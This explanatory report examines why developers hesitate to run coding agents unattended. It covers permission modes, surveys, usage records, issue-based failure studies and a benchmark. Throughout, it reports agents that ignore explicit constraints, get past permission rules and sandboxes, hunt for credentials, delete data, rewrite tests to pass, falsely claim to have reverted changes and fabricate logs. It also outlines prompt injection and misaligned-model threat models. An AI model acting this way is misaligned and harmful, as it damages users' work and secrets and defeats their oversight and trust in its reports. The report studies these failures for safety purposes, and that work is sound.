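# Why developers hesitate to run coding agents unattended

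## What can a coding agent do when nobody is watching?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last. While a chatbot returns code for a programmer to paste in, an agent edits the files itself, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. The best-known products are Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These tools now have millions of users.

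Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that the real gain from a coding agent comes when it works for long stretches without step-by-step approval. It can then compile, hit an error, fix it and carry on, and one developer can keep several agents busy at once. They also point out that an agent running on a developer's laptop has the developer's access rights, including saved logins. Developers who hesitate to leave an agent alone are mostly weighing its independence against this access.

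### The loop and the shell

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the model's actions and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's usage, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. The harness gives the model tools for reading files, editing files, searching, and running commands in the shell, the text interface from which developers start programs. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. The harness runs the call, refuses it, or prompts the user for approval, then adds the result to the text the model reads next.

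Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A long session can go through hundreds of such rounds.

Shell commands are harder to restrict than the built-in file editor. The editor is part of the harness's code, so the harness can check which file the model wants to change and apply a rule such as "ask before writing outside the project folder". A shell command starts another program, and the harness can check only the line of text that starts it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which this difference defeated the rules. After a harness refused to let an agent read a file with the built-in tool, the agent could print the same file with `cat`. A rule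 against the delete command `rm` doesn't stop the agent from deleting the file with a line of Python.

Makers of harnesses have tried to catch unsafe commands with filters. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, three ship with more than a hundred rules for sorting shell commands into safe and unsafe. But the rules match a command's wording, which is a poor guide to what it does. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the normal way to build a program in the language Rust. A person who approves the command sees only `cargo build`, but if one of the project's libraries is malicious, the command can run a hidden script that reads the developer's SSH key (a file that logs its owner in to other computers) and alters the shell's settings.

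Removing a coding agent's shell access is hardly practical, because its built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations. An agent that cannot run the compiler or the tests loses most of its usefulness.

### What comes with the user's account

Operating systems grant rights to user accounts, so a coding agent, like any other program a developer starts, normally gets all the rights of that developer's account. Anthropic's list of what Claude Code can access includes "any command you could run".

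A coding agent that runs under the developer's account can access the project, as well as personal documents and other projects in the same home directory. It can also access credentials stored in configuration files and environment variables, including SSH keys, cloud logins and access tokens for outside services. The agent can use a saved cloud login without reading it, because the cloud service's command-line program loads the login automatically. Anything the agent does through that program happens in the developer's name. The agent can also download and send data over the network, and it can start containers without a password if the developer can.

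A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. Developers use containers to run a database or a web server without installing it directly on the machine. A container can also serve as a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files, networks or processes the agent can reach. The agent can still damage or leak whatever the developer puts inside the container.

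The harness can limit the access an agent inherits, and products differ in how much they limit it by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine starts with network access off and can write only to the current project folder and temporary directories. If a command fails inside this sandbox, Codex can ask to run it again outside. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on.

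Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and how much that failure could damage, which security engineers call its blast radius. It reports that better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but that the possible damage keeps growing because people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely grants Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

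### Degrees of supervision

A run is unattended when no person reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. A developer who watches the commands scroll past is still running the agent unattended, because most commands will finish before the developer can object.

Harnesses offer a range of settings between full review and none.

| Level | In Claude Code | In Codex | What happens to a risky shell command |
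|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Manual mode | "Untrusted" approval policy | It waits for the user |
| Auto mode | Auto mode | Auto-review | A second model allows or blocks it |
| Bypass mode | `bypassPermissions` | `--yolo` | It runs at once, with few exceptions |
| No interface | `claude -p` | `codex exec` | It runs or fails according to the settings |

In Manual mode, the harness shows a permission prompt before most edits, shell commands and network requests, and the user must approve each action before it runs. A looser variant lets the agent edit, move and delete files inside the project without approval, but most other commands still require it.

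Auto mode hands the decision to approve an action to a second model, which misses some dangerous actions. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and recent versions extend that to terminal sessions on every plan. An ordinary Claude Code session therefore runs mostly unattended unless the user has chosen otherwise. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only in special cases, such as after the second model has blocked three actions in a row. Codex's Auto-review covers fewer actions because its reviewing model checks only requests that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, and actions inside the sandbox go ahead unreviewed.

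Bypass mode turns off permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that rules forbidding specific actions still apply, and that Claude Code still asks before running a recognised command to delete the home directory. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses to run the command. The same page advises developers to use the mode only in isolated environments.

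OpenAI's `--yolo` switch for Codex removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Codex can also run inside the sandbox without ever asking for approval. Such a run is just as unattended, but the agent can do far less damage.

The least supervised runs have no interface. A script or a build server starts them, and nobody is there to answer a permission request. They are not necessarily the least restricted. When a developer starts `claude -p` without choosing a mode, current versions refuse every action that would have needed approval. If the job then fails for lack of permission, the developer may be tempted to grant every permission because that is the quickest fix. These runs also lose one check. In an interactive auto-mode session, Claude Code asks before the agent's file tools first read something outside the project. Anthropic notes that with no interface, those reads proceed without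 asking.

### One ordinary task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to upgrade one library, start a test database in a container, run the tests and push the result as a new branch. Many developers do the same work by hand every day.

To upgrade the library, the agent first changes a version number in the project's manifest, the file that lists the libraries the project needs. A mistake here is easy to undo, because Git, which records successive versions of the code, can restore the old line, and Claude Code saves a copy of each file before its editing tool changes it. The agent then runs the package manager, which downloads the new version and may run code that came with it, with all the developer's rights. Vyskočil and colleagues warn that a library that was trustworthy for years can turn malicious in a minor upgrade, and cite the March 2026 attack on Axios, a library for making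 web requests. The developer can remove a bad package afterwards, but "a leaked credential cannot be unread", as Zhong and colleagues put it, so the developer has to cancel and replace every key the code could have reached. Close supervision is of limited help, because the approval prompt would show a normal install command. Auto mode allows the agent to install declared libraries by default.

An agent that starts a database in a new container can delete that container without losing anything. However, an older container may already be using the same name or network port, and the agent may remove it to make room. One command restores the database software, but data that existed only inside the old container can be recovered only from a backup, if there is one. Claude Code's undo function covers file edits, not databases. Auto mode's standard rules do block the agent from removing data-holding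 resources it did not create in the session, unless the user named them.

When an agent runs a project's tests, the code connects to whichever database its settings name. If the settings still point to a shared server, a test suite that empties its tables before each test will empty the shared ones. Restoring them requires a backup, and anything written since that backup is lost. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a related incident inside the company, in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, which serves live users. Agents also sometimes rewrite a failing test so that it passes instead of fixing the program. Git can reverse the edit, but somebody has to notice it first.

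Pushing a branch copies the agent's work to the team's shared server. An unwanted branch is easy to delete, but if the agent has committed a password, deleting the branch doesn't remove the password from copies that colleagues or automated systems have already fetched. A push can also trigger automatic jobs, including the release of the software to users. If the server rejects the push because someone else has added to the branch, the agent may try a force push, which overwrites the shared history, and the team then has to recover the lost commits from another copy. Auto mode blocks force pushes by default. It now permits ordinary pushes to the repository's main branch, which the rules Anthropic described in March blocked.

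Anthropic graded the harm in recorded sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action within the project, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The example task is awkward to supervise because you can't tell from a command alone how it would score. The same test command can be harmless or score 7, depending on one line in a settings file.

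### Four causes of a dangerous action

The threat model that Anthropic published with auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

Anthropic lists overeager behaviour first, and its log of internal incidents includes several cases. The agent understands what the user wants but takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches", listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. Another hit a login error and began searching the machine for other access tokens. This behaviour is hard to catch because every step looks like sensible problem-solving. Removing a container because it occupies the right port would also count as overeager.

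An agent can make an honest mistake by misjudging how much its action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have been a colleague's. Running a test against the wrong database is the same kind of error.

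Prompt injection is an attempt to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. The new library's documentation, for example, could contain an instruction for coding agents to send a configuration file to some address. Unlike the malicious package described above, whose code does its damage as soon as it runs, planted text has no effect until the agent acts on it.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and an observer who saw only the escape could not tell whether the model was overeager or misaligned. Anthropic says the defence in all four cases is to block the action. It tuned auto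 mode for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those.

Developers still need different precautions for each cause. A precise request leaves less room for overeager steps but does nothing about instructions planted in a file. Developers also can't count on better models to address every cause. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

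## What do developers refuse to delegate, and what do they do in practice?

Most developers surveyed on the subject say they would never let a coding agent see sensitive data or act as administrator. Yet a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. Some of these developers are probably breaking their own rules, while others may use the mode only where little can go wrong.

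### Permissions developers say they would refuse

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 people, half of them in Sweden and most at large companies. They turned the recurring answers into a questionnaire with fixed options, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of these had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the permission questions. The main answers are below. "Root" is the administrator account, which can change anything on the machine.

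| Attitude | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Root access | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | An action that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
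| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Work in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Access with a clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |

Most respondents are wary of letting agents delete things, but fewer than a quarter rule it out. The interviews suggest this is because developers can prepare to undo a deletion. One developer, whose agent had once asked to delete the C drive, keeps backups and uses Git for this purpose, but still asks the agent to explain any deletion it proposes and then prefers to do it by hand. Backups can't undo the leak of a password. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers judge a request partly by whether they could reverse the result, and they suggest that permission prompts should state whether an action is reversible.

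Developers' answers about read-only access and sensitive data conflict. Nearly all are more comfortable with read-only access, but that still lets an agent open a file of credentials. An agent also normally inherits the developer's saved logins, so a developer who would never grant that access has to remove it.

Some interviewees would not let an agent perform Git operations on its own, although GitHub's coding agent routinely creates commits and pushes them to its own branch. Others decided mainly by whether an action fit the task, so they would approve one request and decline a similar one that seemed unrelated.

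Of the 115 respondents, 62.6% doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed to take. One interviewee had refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace for a change to one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. That agent had stayed within its permissions, so reviewing each permission prompt more strictly would not have helped.

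Despite these doubts, 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees admitted to partial understanding or none. Salerno and colleagues point out that people tend to overrate their own understanding. An interviewer can also press for detail, and several interviewees who understood an agent's output turned out to know little about how the agent chose its actions or used their data.

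These findings come from a convenience sample recruited through the researchers' own contacts, Reddit and social networks, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to reply. Even a random sample of 107 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the top three refusals are too close to rank reliably, but the much lower figure for deletion probably reflects a real difference. The permission figures exclude the eight people who had never noticed a permission request, some of whom may run everything in bypass mode.

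### Accuracy and security in the large surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about agents in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Of the 28,930 people who answered those questions, 87% were concerned about accuracy and 81% about the security and privacy of data. Only 28% said that their company's rules kept them from using agents, so many developers were worried about agents even where their employers allowed them.

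Strong concern has since fallen. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 1,100 people from late April. In it, 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern, down from 57%, and 44% strongly agreed that security was, down from 56%. Over the same period, the share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. Experience may have reassured people, and daily users were somewhat less worried. But Stack Overflow did not follow the same respondents between surveys, so part of the change may come from who answered.

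Although their concern had fallen, most of them still supervised their agents. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of 14,304 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Developers can verify an agent's code after the run by reading the changes and running the tests before using it, but checking afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already run a command that emptied a live database.

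Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 questions about trust in AI are too different to support its claim of a huge increase in trust, from 31% to more than 87%. Respondents in 2025 rated their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust, while those in 2026 chose among conditions for trusting AI. The 87% therefore includes people who trust AI "for low-risk work tasks only".

Developers' use of AI is consistent with conditional trust. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. In 2025, Stack Overflow reported that 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but that percentage covers only people who had ruled AI out for at least one task. Adding up the published answers puts the share with no such plans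 at about 65% of everyone who answered for deployment.

These surveys are large but not necessarily representative. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Frequent visitors to the site are therefore more likely to see the survey, and a developer who now takes every question to an agent may never see it.

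### What users do with the settings

Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting, though the best published ones cover a single product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which no action waits for the user, about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so the higher figure didn't simply come from people leaving the settings alone.

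The rise may overstate how much individuals change. The analysis, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing than others to drop the prompts from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, beginners seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

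That is plausible, but an interruption often comes too late to stop a single dangerous command, and people mostly interrupt for reasons other than preventing damage. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing, committing or deploying the code. These users resemble the survey respondents who keep production work for themselves.

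When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it reported that 25% of interactive sessions had started in bypass mode and that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% combines very different decisions, because exempting a routine test command gives up much less control than turning off every prompt.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had settings files with an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. An allow-rule can be much broader than it looks. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets the agent do almost anything it could do in the shell.

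Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules, like the Python one, allow nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Almost half of all users have in effect switched off the prompts for shell commands if the first reading is right, and nearly a quarter have if the second is. Sessions with such rules can look supervised because the harness still prompts for other actions, so counting only the sessions that start in bypass mode understates how much work goes unreviewed. These very broad rules don't apply while auto mode is on.

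Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for manual approval, so it had a reason to publish numbers that make manual approval look weak. The numbers also cover only Claude Code, while GitHub Copilot was the most widely used coding assistant in Stack Overflow's April survey.

### How caution and bypass mode fit together

The surveys and the usage records differ partly because the surveys count people, while the 25% is a share of sessions. Heavy users start more sessions, so they count for more in that share. Suppose one user in ten always chose bypass mode and started three times as many sessions as each of the others, who never used it. A quarter of all sessions would then start in bypass mode.

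The gap also shrinks when researchers ask about behaviour instead of principles. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Among Stack Overflow's April respondents, 63% rarely or never use autopilot, so up to 37% use it more often. Both figures are close to the share of sessions that Anthropic's most experienced users run with full auto-approval, though the survey figures are shares of people.

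A developer can refuse an agent root access and still let it run unwatched. One interviewee was happy to let an agent run unwatched for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, as long as it stayed in its working directory. Others paid less attention once the agent was in a sandbox. Nearly a third of the survey respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A developer who uses bypass mode in a disposable container with no credentials inside breaks none of the rules in the table. Anthropic does not report how many of its bypass sessions ran that way, so we can't tell from the 25% how often people acted against their own stated limits.

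Bypass mode also replaces many separate decisions with one. The questionnaire had separate questions about sensitive data, root access and deletion. But a developer who starts a session in bypass mode for convenience also gives the agent permission to read a saved cloud login, and may never see a request they would have refused.

Even people who keep permission prompts on can become less careful as they get used to them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is plenty of time for prompts to become routine. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar: "after that, I stopped caring". A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Respondents were also inconsistent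 about how much attention they pay. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% approve by default. In Claude Code's records, users approve almost every prompt.

Deadlines have a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiredness with prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks altogether.

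Developers seem to approve agents' actions both because they increasingly trust the agents and because they are increasingly tired of prompts, and a record of approvals would look the same in either case. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times, which is a reasoned decision, at least for similar tasks. But the researchers warn against tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because users may click through prompts in a hurry. A harness that treats those clicks as consent would give the agent standing permission for actions the user approved out of fatigue.

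### Do users give agents too little freedom?

Anthropic thinks that, on the whole, users give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds or less, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already do more than people were asking of them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to an influx of new users and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

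Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate is not directly comparable with the length of a Claude Code turn, because METR measures how long the task would take a human and tests models where mistakes have no real consequences.

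The evidence suggests that many users could hand over longer tasks, but it is much less informative about whether they could safely stop reviewing the agent's actions. A 50% success rate may be good enough when a failed attempt only means discarding a branch, but it doesn't measure what the agent might do to a shared database when it fails. Staff at the company that makes the tool are also likely to know its weaknesses better than most users do.

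Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its API, about half of them in software engineering. Claude classified the actions, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. But 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and the rate of irreversible actions may be higher without that supervision.

Models have improved a lot since the study, so the gap between what agents can do unattended and what developers let them do may well be larger now. The gap will be harder to measure from users' settings, though, since many people now use auto mode only because it is the default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A rise in unattended sessions after that is weak evidence that users trust the agent more.

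Developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues mostly wanted firmer limits on agents and better records. When asked what they would change, 57.9% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time.

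## What goes wrong, how often, and how do we know?

Developers still have no reliable figure for how often an unattended agent does damage in ordinary work. Researchers have collected users' reports of failures, which show what kinds of harm occur in real projects but not how often. Benchmarks provide rates, but only for the tasks they include. AI companies also test their newest models before release, but those models have become good at detecting when they are being tested.

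### Failures that users reported

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied the harm coding agents do in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them. They collected 16,586 issues (public reports from users) from the pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two other annotators then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that didn't affect anyone's operations, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

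The annotators sorted the failures into a taxonomy of 33 risk types, which also draws on 185 research papers. To check consistency, the other two annotators each labelled a small batch independently, and their labels almost perfectly matched the first author's. The labels are therefore repeatable, but the annotators still had to take the users' accounts largely on trust.

The table shows the five most common types, followed by some that relate to credentials, costs and APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another.

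| Type of failure | What the agent did | Reports | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Got around an access control or permission boundary | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Lost track of the project's state or of earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
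| Deception | Claimed to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposed credentials or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |
| Resource exhaustion | Used so much computing power that the system crashed | 14 | 2.6% |
| API hallucination | Called a function that does not exist | 10 | 1.8% |
| API misuse | Called a real function incorrectly | 9 | 1.6% |
| Overprovisioning | Set up far larger cloud resources than the task needed | 2 | 0.4% |

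The shares add up to more than 100% because a report can have several labels. "Deception" refers only to the false statement, and Hasan and Biswas make no claim about what the model intended.

One report from September 2025 shows several types of failure in the same incident. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it to add code but never modify what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It then falsely told the developer that it had reverted the change. It had also added a library without checking that the service could run it, which crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback. The developer had set a clear limit, but only in the prompt, so it held only if the model complied.

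False reports of success matter especially in unattended runs, because the agent's closing summary may be the first thing the developer reads. Besides the 86 cases of deception, Hasan and Biswas counted 53 in which the agent fabricated evidence, such as a test log, and 50 in which it confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound.

### How severe the reported failures were

Hasan and Biswas rated each failure on a five-point scale that they adapted from a standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities.

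| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | No immediate effect on operations | A trivial matter of style |
| 2, low | Code becomes harder to maintain | Unjustified restructuring |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Commenting out security logic to get past a failing test |
| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual work | Inventing a Git history to hide errors |
| 5, critical | Immediate and irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |

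Of the failures, 176 were rated high severity and 150 critical, together nearly 60% of the total. The most common consequence was a system that stopped working properly (411 reports), followed by data loss (170) and security breaches (101).

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the developer as well as the agent. In the report behind the critical example, an agent deleted 3,421 lines during an eight-hour session and put 23 days of work at risk. In a project whose owner had committed the code to Git beforehand, recovering from the same deletion might take a few minutes. Some of the critical ratings therefore partly reflect missing backups.

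The 60% is also weak evidence of how severe a typical failure is. People are more likely to file a public report about a lost database than about an unwanted comment in their code, and the annotators had already removed bugs with no operational impact. Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers overrepresent severe and visible failures.

### Few reports about APIs and bills

Developers worry about agents misusing APIs and running up costs. The last four rows of the first table cover at most 35 reports, or 6.4%, but this small share doesn't show that the worries are unfounded.

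API misuse is much less common than secrets leakage or authorisation bypass, partly because the category covers coding errors such as passing arguments to a function in the wrong order. If an agent found a password and used it on a live service, the incident would count as secrets leakage or authorisation bypass. In one report, a developer asked an agent to debug an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine, took secrets from a settings file and put them in a request, which left them in an outside service's logs.

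The number of overprovisioning reports, two, is also a poor guide to costs. Hasan and Biswas found financial loss in 48 incidents and attributed it mainly to overprovisioning, but two reports can't account for most of those incidents, so other failures must have cost money too. Developers can also notice a charge long after the run that caused it. In one of the two reports, a $2,400 cloud bill went unnoticed for six months. Other developers with unexpected charges may have contacted the cloud provider and never filed an issue.

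### The missing denominator

To calculate a failure rate from these reports, researchers would need to know the number of runs and the share of failures that users report. Hasan and Biswas have neither number. If users publicly report one in a hundred destructive operations and the 134 reports came from 100 million runs, the rate would be about one in 7,500. If users report one in ten and there were a billion runs, it would be about one in 750,000. A developer might reasonably behave very differently at these two rates.

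The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bug fixing and system setup account for over 65% of the reported failures, and Hasan and Biswas at one point infer that giving an agent more power to change things makes a breakdown more likely. They may well be right, but bug fixing and system setup could simply be the tasks people most often give to agents. When discussing the study's limits, they acknowledge that the figures do not estimate relative risk.

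The share of severe failures within each task is better evidence, because calculating it doesn't require a count of successful runs. About 65% of the reported bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were of high or critical severity, compared with fewer than half of those in optimisation and documentation. This difference fits the idea that an agent does more harm when its task involves changing a working system, though selective reporting could still distort the comparison.

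Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The monthly number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, then fluctuated between 99 and 182 for the rest of the year. More people were using agents, and Claude Code's popularity alone could explain many of the reports. Labels for contextual forgetting, however, fell every month, from 22 in September to 5 in January 2026. Hasan and Biswas suggest that newer models could keep more of a session in context, though users often didn't report which model they were using.

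The study also can't show whether closer supervision would have prevented these failures, because it doesn't compare runs with and without a person approving each action. It does record signs of autonomy, such as whether the agent ran terminal commands. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of filesystem damage, but they have no count of successful runs either.

### What an agent's apology is worth

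Reports are more reliable about what happened than about why. Hasan and Biswas attribute 44.6% of the incidents to the agent giving too little priority to the user's constraints, and 22.3% to it taking shortcuts that hide errors without fixing them. Some of their evidence for such causes comes from agents' own accounts of their mistakes, quoted by users, such as "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it."

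Breunig argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. The model composes its explanation from the conversation so far, which by then usually includes the user's accusation. It may describe a plausible motive whether or not that motive played any part in the original action. The command history and the changed files are much better evidence.

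Breunig was writing about a wave of claims in November 2026 that Claude was silently sabotaging projects, especially in machine learning. Users had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had earlier put hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, then reversed the decision under criticism. Someone who remembers this may report an ordinary mistake as sabotage, so complaints can rise even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

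### Counting violations in a benchmark

Researchers who run the agents themselves know how many runs there were. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 7,427 small tasks from 115 real software projects. In each task, an agent has to complete a function, delete a file, move a function to another file, or run or test a function. The benchmark records whether the agent did what it was asked and what else it did.

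The benchmark has 11 measures. Four use a parser, a program that breaks source code into its parts, to compare the agent's code with the original. They can detect broken syntax, a changed function interface, or edits to text that the agent should have left alone. Three compare the project's files before and after the run to find any that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. The other four require judgement, so another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the log of the run and assesses whether the agent read the right files, changed the computing environment unnecessarily, wasted resources or failed the task.

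Do and colleagues tested three open-source harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno) with three models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each combination of harness and model attempted about 1,000 tasks. The table shows four of the results as percentages of runs.

| Harness and model | Changed a docstring when completing a function | Deleted a wrong file in file tasks | Changed the environment when running or testing code | Failed to run or test as asked |
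|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 50.5 | 24.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 45.5 |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder | 22.0 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 66.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 17.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 26.7 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 31.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 98.0 |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 97.5 |
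| Agno, Qwen3-Coder | 3.8 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 83.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 0.5 |

### Trivial and serious violations

Some of the most striking figures describe fairly harmless behaviour. For example, Do and colleagues highlight that agents modified the user's input in 50.5% of cases, but in those tasks the measure covers only docstrings, the notes inside functions that explain what they do. Rewording a docstring is annoying and could mislead a later reader, but it doesn't break the program.

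They also report that agents failed to read the necessary files correctly in up to 98.5% of cases. This measure counts agents that skip a required file, which can lead to real errors, but also agents that open just one unnecessary file. Claude Code left unrequested files behind in 79% of the tasks that involved running or testing code, but such files are typically test scripts and are easy to remove.

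Deleting the wrong file is more serious, but the rates in the table come largely from one kind of task, in which the agent had to find and delete a file that the researchers had copied into a folder from another project. With GPT-5, smolagents deleted a wrong file in 92% of these tasks and in at most 4% of any other type of file task. When agents were only completing functions, no combination of agent and model made unrequested deletions in more than 0.5% of runs, but the rate reached 3.5% when agents were running or testing code. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to run a function, but it overwrote one of the project's source files with dummy content and then deleted it while cleaning up.

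Agents in the benchmark therefore seldom deleted anything when the task didn't involve deletion, but they were unreliable at choosing what to delete. Even if each run had an independent 0.5% chance of an unwanted deletion, the chance of at least one in 100 runs would be about 39%.

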